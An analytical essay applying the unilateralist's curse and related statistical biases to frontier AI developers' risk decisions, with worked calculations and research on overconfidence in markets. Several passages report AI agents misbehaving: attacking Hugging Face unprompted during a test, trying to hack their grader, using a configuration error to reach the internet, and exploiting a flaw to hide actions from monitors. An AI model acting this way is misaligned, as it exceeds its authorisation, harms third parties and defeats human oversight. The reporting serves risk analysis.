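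In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion. He told nobody at first, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. write that this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs, but he could not take back what he had told people.

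It is less clear that Rotblat's decision changed the outcome. Other scientists were doing similar experiments, and historians usually credit the British project more to a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat was wrong to speak.

### When any one actor can block a good project

The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everybody's consent. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except a giantess named Þökk, so Baldr has to stay in the underworld.

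The same mathematics applies, with the signs reversed, when any one actor can block a project. Suppose a project has a true value of +1 and each of five actors has a 16 percent chance of underestimating it badly enough to block it. The chance that at least one blocks it is 58 percent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the text would hinder peace talks. However, members also use the veto to protect their national interests, so the number of vetoes doesn't show how often an honest misjudgment blocked a good resolution.

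If an agreement to pause AI development works only when every developer joins, the developer that worries least can spoil it. This is another way of describing the unilateralist's curse, because declining to build a dangerous system protects the public only if everyone declines. If each developer could instead veto the others' releases, the most pessimistic one would decide for everyone, and the public would lose some systems that were worth having.

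### The optimizer's curse

A decision-maker with no rivals can suffer from a similar bias. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, she should expect the option she picks to be worth less than she estimated, because she is more likely to pick options she overestimated.

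In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks when the true values differ, because the best option then looks best more often. With true values spaced 1 apart, the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time and has an expected disappointment of 0.54. With a spacing of 2, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. The original article gave these two disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traced to an error in their simulation.

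The optimizer's curse does not always lead to a bad decision. If three options are equally good, the chooser loses nothing by picking the one she overestimates most; she only expects too much from it. In the unilateralist's curse, the alternative is to leave the project alone, so an overestimate can lead someone to pursue a harmful project.

The two curses can combine. Suppose a developer compares three equally safe plans, chooses the one that looks safest, and uses that plan's estimated risk to decide whether to build. This choice alone will tend to make the developer underestimate the risk. If ten developers do this, the most optimistic developer will usually underestimate it even more.

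### The free driver

The economist Martin Weitzman used the term "free driver" for a problem that looks much like the unilateralist's curse but comes from a difference in values. His example was also geoengineering, which may be so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone. Countries could agree about the effects and still want different temperatures, because a hot country may gain from cooling that would harm a cold one.

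Suppose ten AI developers all correctly put the probability that a system would cause a catastrophe at 10 percent. Nine would accept a risk of up to 5 percent, and the tenth would accept up to 12 percent. The tenth builds the system, exposing everyone to a risk that the other nine consider too high.

A developer can also go ahead because it slightly underestimates the risk and tolerates slightly more risk than the public does, even if neither gap would be enough alone. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent and the public would accept 5 percent, but a developer estimates 6 percent and would accept 7 percent, so it builds. It would have declined if it had either an accurate estimate or the public's threshold.

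## How far below the average can the decisive developer's risk estimate fall?

The boldest of the ten teams put the risk at 3 percent when the average was 10 percent, but both figures were assumptions. With standard statistics, one can estimate how large such a gap should be from how much people disagree, how many of them could build the system and how far they share the same mistakes. The calculations below also use assumed inputs, so they illustrate how the effect works and how large it could get, but they don't measure any real AI company's error.

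### Measuring disagreement in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing estimates of small risks. Estimates of 1 and 2 percent are one point apart, and so are estimates of 50 and 51 percent, but in the first pair one estimate is twice the other. Subtracting points can also give an impossible result, since an estimate 11 points below an average of 10 percent would be negative.

Log-odds avoid both problems. The odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −2.20 for 10 percent, −2.94 for 5 percent and −4.60 for 1 percent. Lowering the log-odds by 1 always divides the odds by about 2.7, and the probability never reaches zero.

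Suppose the estimates of everyone who could build frontier AI follow a normal distribution in log-odds, centred on 10 percent with a standard deviation, or spread, of 1.5. About two thirds of them then put the risk between 2.4 and 33 percent. They disagree much more than the ten teams, whose estimates have a spread of about 0.56. Half the estimates are below 10 percent, but the average probability is nearly 17 percent because the highest estimates pull it up. For now, let the true risk be 10 percent.

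### Optimism at entry

If people enter the field only when they put the risk below 5 percent, about 31 percent of them enter. The average log-odds of those who do are

*μ* − *σφ*(*z*)/*Φ*(*z*),

where *μ* is the centre, *σ* the spread and *z* the distance from the centre to the cut-off, measured in spreads. *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve and *Φ* the share of people below the cut-off. Here *z* is −0.50, so the average is −2.20 − 1.5 × 0.352/0.309, or −3.91, which corresponds to a probability of about 2 percent. The entrants see about a fifth of the true danger, although nobody has reasoned carelessly or changed her mind.

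Marks (2013) calls this kind of bias the "satisficer's curse". Someone who accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a threshold will, on average, have overvalued it. Unlike the winner's curse, this would affect even a developer with no rivals.

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that rational people who start from different beliefs tend to choose actions whose chances of success they overestimate. In his model, they also credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes. Developers who reasoned this way might take a few lucky years without a disaster as proof of their good judgment.

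The size of the effect depends on the cut-off and the spread of estimates. If people enter when they put the risk below 20 percent, 71 percent enter, and their estimates centre on 5 percent. With the cut-off back at 5 percent, entrants' estimates centre on 2.9 percent if the spread is 1 and on 1.3 percent if it is 2.

A sharp cut-off also exaggerates the effect, because people choose a field for pay, curiosity or colleagues as well as for its safety. The less the danger matters to them, the less their choice reveals about their estimates. Suppose their personal cut-offs vary around 5 percent with the same spread of 1.5, independently of their estimates. Then 36 percent enter, and their estimates centre on 3.6 percent instead of 2 percent.

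### The most optimistic of several developers

Now leave entry aside and draw *N* developers at random from the original population. On average, the lowest of their estimates will fall below the centre, in log-odds, by

*σ*√(1 − *ρ*) × *E*(*N*).

*E*(*N*) is the average of the highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The distribution is symmetric, so the lowest draw is, on average, equally far below the centre. *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between any two developers' errors, from 0 if their errors are independent to 1 if they all make the same mistake.

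For six developers, the online essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives *E*(6) as 1.267. With a spread of 1.5 and independent errors, the shift is 1.90, which takes the lowest estimate from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the shift is 1.34 and the lowest estimate is about 2.8 percent.

These figures are averages, and individual groups vary a lot. In 80 percent of groups of six developers with independent errors, the lowest estimate would be between about 0.5 and 5.2 percent.

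*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example by Smith and Winkler that shows why correlation between errors matters. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the option that looks better usually turns out worse than estimated. If the errors always match, that chance is 50 percent and there is no bias on average.

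The square root in the formula comes from splitting each developer's error into a shared part and an individual part. With a correlation of 0.5, each part accounts for half the variance. The shared part moves all six estimates together, so only the individual part, with a spread of 1.5 × √0.5 = 1.06, can separate the boldest developer from the others.

The table gives the expected lowest estimate when the spread is 1.5, converted from log-odds back to a probability:

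| Number of developers | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

*E*(*N*) grows more slowly as *N* rises, so adding a second and third developer shifts the lowest estimate much more than adding a nineteenth and twentieth. The shift is also proportional to the spread. For six developers with independent errors, the lowest estimate is 5.6 percent if the spread is 0.5, 3.0 percent if it is 1 and 0.9 percent if it is 2. Doubling the spread lowers this estimate as much as raising the number of developers from 6 to 108, so a small industry that disagrees deeply can have a more extreme optimist than a large one that mostly agrees.

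Correlated errors bring the boldest developer's estimate closer to the rest of the group's, but they don't make it more reliable. With a correlation of 0.5, the shared mistake alone could easily move the centre of the group's estimates down to 3.7 percent or up to 24 percent. The chance that at least one of six developers puts the risk below 5 percent is 89 percent if their errors are independent, 68 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 31 percent if all six make the same mistake. Correlation therefore lowers the chance that somebody goes ahead wrongly. But when all six are wrong together, no cautious developer can warn the others, and averaging their estimates doesn't correct the mistake.

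The spread of developers' answers in a survey reflects only the errors they don't share, because a mistake common to all of them creates no disagreement. If a survey found a spread of 1.5, that figure would already be *σ*√(1 − *ρ*), and multiplying it by √(1 − *ρ*) again would understate how far the boldest developer's estimate falls below the average.

### Why the two shifts don't add up

If we draw six developers with independent errors from those who entered, the lowest risk estimate is about 0.65 percent. Entry lowered the average by 1.71 in log-odds, and picking the lowest of six lowered it by 1.90, but the two reductions can't simply be added. The 1.90 applies to six people drawn from the whole population, and entry has already removed everyone above 5 percent, leaving estimates with a spread of only 0.78. Adding the two would give 0.3 percent, which is less than half the estimate for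 the narrower group.

If 31 percent of people enter, six entrants come from a pool of about nineteen. The most optimistic of the nineteen is also the most optimistic of the six, because the thirteen who stayed out all had higher risk estimates. Her estimate should therefore be close to the lowest of nineteen random draws, which is about 0.7 percent.

With a sharp cut-off, then, entry removes the people who disagree most with the boldest person but leaves her estimate unchanged. The six entrants' estimates centre on about 2 percent, so a developer at 0.65 percent looks only moderately optimistic beside her competitors, though her estimate is far below the 10 percent at the centre of the whole pool.

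### When the optimists know something

So far we have treated every difference between estimates as an error, but developers may also disagree because their systems differ in safety or because some of them have better evidence.

Suppose half the variance comes from real differences between the developers' systems and half from independent errors. The boldest of six still estimates 1.6 percent, but about half of her distance from the centre is justified, so the best guess at her system's true risk is 4.1 percent. She understates the danger by a factor of 2.5 instead of 6, and she is right to build under the ten teams' threshold of 5 percent. In this example, building remains the right choice as long as real differences make up more than about 39 percent of the variance.

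Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the optimizer's curse by combining each estimate with what the decision-maker believed before the analysis, and giving noisier estimates less weight. Ben-Haim agrees that this removes the bias but asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. An oil company can compare its old estimates with what its wells produced, but an AI developer has no record of past catastrophes from which to learn how much of the disagreement over risk is noise. An optimist will also tend to think that her own low estimate contains little noise.

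Better evidence about the technology in general can instead mean that the assumed centre is wrong. If the people who know most also give the lowest estimates, the true risk may be 3 percent instead of 10. The boldest developer's estimate of 1.6 percent would still be too low, but going ahead would be the right decision. The calculation only estimates how far the decisive developer is likely to be from the centre, so it doesn't measure any error in the centre itself.

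### From whether to build to how fast

A developer can spend longer testing a risky system instead of abandoning it. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) treats geoengineering as a similar choice of degree, in which a country can do too much or too little and the two mistakes can differ greatly in how much harm they do.

Suppose a new AI system starts with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and every six months of testing halves the risk. As before, the system brings benefits worth 100, and a catastrophe does harm worth 2,000. Each month of delay reduces the net benefit by 2. Testing remains worthwhile until another month would prevent less than 2 in expected harm, which happens when the remaining risk is about 0.9 percent.

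Every well-meaning developer aims for that same 0.9 percent. But one who starts from a lower estimate thinks she has reached it sooner. The table compares the two expected lowest estimates for six developers, a correct estimate, and the expected highest of six when errors are independent:

| Estimated risk before testing | Months of testing | True risk at release | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
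| 1.6% | 5.5 | 5.3% | −17 |
| 2.8% | 10.2 | 3.1% | +18 |
| 10% | 21.2 | 0.9% | +40 |
| 43% | 33.7 | 0.2% | +28 |

Without any testing, the system would have a net value of −100, so a developer whose only options were to build it immediately or never should decline. With nearly two years of testing, its net value would be 40. The most optimistic developer finishes about sixteen months too early, which makes a good project harmful.

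The estimates of 1.6 and 43 percent are equally far from 10 percent in log-odds, but society loses 57 from the optimist's mistake and only 12 from the pessimist's. This is because the optimist skips the months in which testing removes the most danger, while the pessimist adds a year of testing that removes very little. The pessimist's mistake could be the worse one if the catastrophe were milder or delay did more harm.

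The damage the optimist does also depends on her rivals. Suppose there are six developers, and each accounts for a sixth of the benefits, the danger and the losses from delay. One estimates the risk at 1.6 percent, and the other five correctly estimate it at 10 percent. If the five can ignore her, they test for 21 months while she releases after five and a half, and the total risk is about 1.6 percent, slightly less than double what it would be if all six tested for 21 months.

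If the five would lose their customers by coming second, they may release when she does, which raises the total risk to 5.3 percent. Their estimates haven't changed, and each of them knows that the testing is too short, but one developer's belief gap now determines when all six release. The five can limit the risk by ignoring her only if her own system carries a modest share of the danger. If it could cause the whole catastrophe by itself, as in the case of the ten teams, their waiting would not protect anyone.

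The most optimistic developer may not be the fastest, either, because moving fast in frontier AI takes scarce engineers and a great deal of computing power, which that developer may lack. In geoengineering, by contrast, a free driver would need only about $8 billion a year, according to rough estimates that Weitzman reports.

Suppose the best-equipped of six developers is always the fastest. If equipment is uncorrelated with optimism, the fastest developer's estimate will centre on 10 percent, like everyone else's, and the bias disappears. With a correlation of 0.25, the expected estimate falls to 6.5 percent, and with 0.7, to 2.9 percent. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* includes simulations of how often the same member of a group comes first on two correlated measures. In a group of six, this happens about 26 percent of the time when the correlation is 0.25, compared with 17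 percent by chance. The correlation has to be about 0.7 for the best-equipped developer to have an even chance of also being the most optimistic.

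## Does frontier AI development meet the conditions for the unilateralist's curse?

The calculations above assume several developers who can each build the same dangerous system alone, make partly independent mistakes about it, and cannot undo their decision. Real AI companies fit these assumptions well for some actions and badly for others. Publishing an open-weight model fits best. Starting a bigger training run fits less well, because few companies can pay for one and a company can stop it partway through.

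### How many developers could go ahead?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei assumes a "sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So if one company declines to build a system, several others will probably face the same choice within a year.

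Cost keeps the group of frontier developers small. Pretraining, in which a language model acquires its basic abilities from a dataset, is the slowest and most expensive stage of development, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, and very few organisations could raise a similar amount.

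The number of actors with a given capability grows over time. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so an ability that one company has in January may be available to many actors by August. In the earlier example of a harmful project, the chance that somebody goes ahead rose from 16 percent with one actor to 97 percent with twenty.

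The latecomers face a different choice, however, because they can remove a model's safeguards or connect it to new tools without training anything. Some of them will be criminals, and the unilateralist's curse applies only to people who mean well.

### Can one developer settle the matter?

No law or treaty requires an American company to get its rivals' consent before training a larger model. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, and the White House accord they signed in September is voluntary. But developers still depend on others for chips, electricity and investment. Siegler also mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, so a company might be able to train a system alone but not sell it.

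The model also assumes that the project's value is the same whoever carries it out. Amodei rejects that assumption for AI, arguing that the danger depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, what safeguards it adds and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the developer that goes ahead may be the safest rather than the most mistaken, and a careful company that stays out leaves the work to careless ones.

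His argument has a weakness that he partly acknowledges. He hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, and thinks they do so more readily when Anthropic leads, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example induces others to race as well. A fair estimate of the risk from a careful developer's system would have to include the risk from less careful systems that it prompts others to build sooner. Each company also judges its own carefulness, and has an obvious interest in judging it favorably.

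### Do developers make the same mistakes?

AI developers read much of the same research, hire from the same small pool of people and sometimes use the same outside testers. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. This overlap makes the developers' errors correlated, so one developer is less likely to be alone in its optimism, and all of them are more likely to make the same mistake.

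Each company also has evidence that the others lack, because it sees its own unreleased models first. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found a flaw that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They did not publish the finding until October.

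Developers can also interpret the same facts differently. Armstrong points out that rare disasters leave little data, so anyone estimating their probability has to rely on theory, and different theories lead to very different estimates. He expects the curse to be worse for such risks. Nobody has measured how strongly AI developers' errors are correlated, but the correlation is probably higher for errors about facts that everyone can see than for errors in judging a catastrophe that has never happened.

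### Who bears the harm, and can anyone undo it?

The public shares the harm from a catastrophe, but the developer keeps a large part of the profit. That breaks the assumption in the unilateralist's curse model that everyone acts for the common good. The curse remains a problem, since a company that wants to win can also underestimate the danger.

So far, developers have been able to reverse most of their mistakes. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, halt a training run or shut down a group of agents, but it can't recall weights that strangers have copied. Stopping also doesn't always remove the danger. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose systems become risky once their capabilities pass a slowly rising safety threshold. If the firms stop above the threshold, the risk continues until safety research catches up.

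The outlook worsens as systems become more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears, without giving a calculation, that within six to twelve months a misbehaving swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

### Does the curse matter in practice?

Even where the conditions hold, institutions may keep the damage small. Armstrong accepts the mathematics but doubts that a single city would cool the planet over the world's objections, because governments usually settle such matters through long negotiations, which also make them share what they know. He imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects through a computer search. Even if rival searchers might not pass it on, she almost certainly should, because later trials are designed to catch such mistakes. Markets also benefit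 from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless.

Armstrong makes exceptions for extreme but unlikely harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016 he wrote that future AI, though not the AI of that time, would fall under all three. AI companies have since adopted a good deal of testing, but none as strict as the years of compulsory trials for new drugs. When METR and Redwood published the weaknesses they had found at OpenAI, the company said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

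*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the consensus have often done great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. The essay argues that loyalty, habit and the fear of punishment already hold most lone actors back, so a general rule against acting alone would slow progress everywhere. It adds that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people understand the dangers well and lone altruists cause little of the trouble.

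Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning people who could each act alone should do so less often, but they admit that it might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have kept silent under it, since most of his colleagues with access would have voted against the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggest that the curse may have done some good by offsetting too much deference to authority, and that this deference has since weakened in science.

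If that is right, the case for restraint in AI depends on whether other pressures already hold developers back. Most commercial pressure pushes them forward. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense competitive pressure on each company "not to unilaterally slow".

The historical examples also differ from AI in how much harm a mistaken lone actor could have done. Semmelweis and Tubman did not put the whole world at risk. One commenter on the essay compares AI with the machine gun, which somebody else would have invented slightly later, and argues that some new inventions could instead determine whether humanity survives. That claim can't be tested against history, because nobody would be left to record such a failure. The curse does give the most optimistic developer a reason to distrust its own estimate,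 but the essay is right that the curse can't show that a particular AI system is dangerous.

### The horsepox synthesis

In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had built the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox isn't known to be dangerous to people, and the team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine from it. But it is closely related to smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980, and critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Gregory Lewis asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that February whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

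The work meets several of the conditions. It reportedly cost about $100,000, so a number of laboratories could have afforded it. One team was enough to do it, the whole world would share the harm from a smallpox outbreak, and nobody can take back a published method once people have read it.

Journal editors were in the same position as the scientists. Two other journals had reportedly rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. If each of three journals has an independent 30 percent chance of accepting a hazardous paper, an author who tries all three will publish it 66 percent of the time, even though each editor would probably reject it.

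The case is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief. Lederman ran the company that paid for the research and hoped to sell the vaccine, so the team wasn't motivated only by the common good. A *PLOS ONE* committee weighed the risks and judged the benefits to be greater. Scientists had known since the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 that they could build a virus from its genetic sequence, so the paper may have added little to the danger. The critics feared an unlikely disaster, not an immediate one, so the lack of a smallpox attack so far doesn't show who was right.

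Frontier AI has far fewer possible actors than virus synthesis because training costs so much more. But those actors are worse informed about each other's work. The editors who refused the horsepox paper had read it, whereas an AI company usually has to judge a rival's unreleased system from the outside.

### Can shared evidence bring developers together?

If developers disagree because they have seen different things, sharing evidence should help. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and all know one another's estimates cannot disagree. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this result helps much in practice. People start from different assumptions, rarely know each other's honest estimates, and often still disagree after thorough briefing.

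But shared evidence can stop a dangerous project without ending the disagreement. Suppose the ten teams from the beginning all learn of an incident, and agree that such an incident is three times as likely if their system would cause a disaster as if it would not. Each team then multiplies its odds of disaster by three. The boldest team's estimate rises from 3 to 8.5 percent and the most cautious team's from 18 to 40 percent. The estimates are as far apart in log-odds as before, but even the lowest is now above the 5 percent threshold, so nobody builds. If the incident were only 1.5 times as likely, the boldest team's estimate would rise to 4.4 percent and it would still go ahead.

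In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Amodei writes that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that they also tried to hack the system that graded them. Every developer could see the incident. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so a developer could reasonably have treated it as a serious warning or as one company's blunder.

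OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, *Time*, 2026). Anthropic, which had found milder incidents of its own, announced at the end of that month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also expressed support.

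The four executives did not reach their apparent agreement independently, because three of them were responding to Amodei's argument. According to another comment on the essay about the curse, when most people take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement adds little to the guru's own view.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, he implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Rendall and colleagues note that a month earlier he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation". The delay suggests that he takes some of the risks seriously, so his position doesn't prove that he thinks AI is safer than the others do. But if each company decides for itself when to wait, the company least worried about the risks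 will delay the least.

### What developers have done since

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The two pauses show that OpenAI will stop training to fix its own failures, but they provide less evidence about how it responds to failures elsewhere.

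The other companies are more informative on that point, since they kept releasing new models through the autumn. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If his account is accurate, the delay is better evidence of real concern about risk than a pause after a break-in would be.

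It is still a modest step, because the company's smaller experiments continue. It may also have a financial motive. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of its article, cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argues that slower development suits the companies because each new model costs more than the last.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on the same day on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed that the industry should slow down. Nvidia sells equipment for AI data centres, so his view may reflect his interests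 as much as his estimate of the danger.

None of these companies has published its estimate of the probability of catastrophe before and after the Hugging Face attack, so we can't tell whether their beliefs converged. Their behaviour could have changed even if their beliefs did not converge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that care only about their profits always race when the risk of disaster is low enough, and cannot both keep racing in equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A frightening incident could therefore slow selfish rivals, and a public promise to slow down could matter if the others believed it.

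Secrecy makes such a promise harder to believe. When firms in the model can hide new capabilities until release, one that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, partly to give the industry a common yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their progress hard to compare.

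## Do overconfident people enter other industries too often?

Founders, inventors and oil companies usually find out whether their forecasts were right, unlike AI developers who estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Economists and psychologists have used these outcomes, and experiments with small laboratory markets, to study whether overconfidence causes excess entry, in which more people enter a market than can expect to profit from it.

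Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three mistakes that researchers have called overconfidence. A runner who expects to finish a marathon in four hours and takes five has overestimated her performance. If she expects to beat most of the field and finishes near the back, she has overplaced herself. If she is sure of finishing within two minutes of four hours, when she could easily be half an hour out, her estimate is too precise. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a survey in which American finance chiefs gave ranges they thought 80 percent likely to contain the stock market's return for the year, but only 33 percent of the ranges did.

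### Betting on skill

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo ran an experiment in which players decided each round, all at the same time, whether to enter a market whose capacity they knew. If the capacity was four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10. Nine entrants therefore broke even as a group, since five of them lost $10 each, and more than nine lost money overall.

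Chance determined the players' ranks in some rounds, and a test of skill determined them in others. The players took the test only after making all their choices. More players entered when skill counted. Most predicted the number of entrants without bias, so they hadn't overlooked the competition. Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, say the players expected to make money themselves while other entrants lost it.

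The difference was much larger in groups whose members had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their pay. People who are good at quizzes are more likely to volunteer for such an experiment, but the volunteers seem to have compared themselves with people in general rather than with the other volunteers they were competing against. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect".

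Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, object that higher entry in the skill rounds does not prove overconfidence. A player who knows she is good at tests has a reason to expect a high rank when skill sets the ranks, but nobody has one when chance does. If the market is small and failure is expensive, sensible players may therefore enter more often when skill counts. This is a good objection to the comparison between skill and chance, but it weakens the result for volunteers less, because a sensible volunteer would expect stronger opponents and become more cautious.

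### Easy and hard tasks

People tend to rank themselves too high relative to others on easy tasks and too low on hard ones. Moore and Cain (2007) explain why in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*. Suppose everyone gets 9 out of 10 on an easy quiz. A player who is unsure of her score might guess 8. She knows even less about the other players, so she guesses closer to the middle for them, perhaps 7, and concludes that she is above average. On a hard quiz where everyone gets 2, she might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, and conclude that she is below average.

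Starting a company is hard, so from this finding we would expect founders to be modest. Cain and colleagues argue that founders are confident because they choose where to compete. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz of ten questions each. Each person could then compete for a prize on one of the quizzes or take a 10 percent chance of $15. People who ranked higher among a quiz's entrants had better odds of winning its prize. The prize was $45 for one quiz and $90 for the other.

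Of the participants, 64 percent chose to compete on the easy quiz, 21 percent chose the hard quiz, and 15 percent stayed out. Of the 103 people who competed on the easy quiz, 81 would have had a higher expected payoff on the hard one. People tended to choose the quiz on which they thought they had beaten others. How well they thought they had done in absolute terms did not predict their choice. Half the participants had to estimate everyone's scores before choosing, but this made no difference to how many chose the easy quiz.

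The 33 people who chose the hard quiz thought they had answered 5.3 questions correctly on average, but they had answered 2.3. They were still right to think they were better than average, because the average for all 160 participants was 1.9. A group can therefore judge its rank correctly and still be badly wrong about how well it will do. Part of the error is unavoidable on a hard quiz, since someone who scores 1 or 2 has far more room to guess too high than too low.

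Cain and colleagues also looked for the effect in real markets. They asked 277 people at an American university how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries, and compared the answers with the number of new firms in each of 118 industries. Industries that people thought they understood better had more new firms, even after controlling for how hard people thought they were to enter. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the question didn't separate absolute from relative confidence, and an industry that looks easy to understand may also be a sensible one to enter.

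According to Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Overestimate Their Abilities While Others Underestimate*, two later field studies found that people who wrongly think they are better than average mostly misjudge their own performance, while those who wrongly think they are worse than average tend to misjudge other people's. If that holds for founders, giving overconfident founders more information about their rivals may not help much.

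### Inventors who were told to stop

Independent inventors risk more than quiz players because they spend their own money. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Thomas Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza, 2007) reports a survey of inventors whom experts had advised to abandon their projects. The advice was a good guide to a project's prospects, yet 29 percent of the inventors kept spending money and 51 percent kept spending time.

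The inventors were more optimistic than the general population and more overconfident in their own judgment, but of the two traits, only optimism helped to explain who carried on. After the advice, optimists spent 166 percent more than pessimists. Past spending also had an effect, and an inventor who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza's earlier thesis on Canadian inventors, also found an effect of optimism and none of overconfidence. An exaggerated sense of control over events mattered too in that study. The two studies share an author and a similar design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

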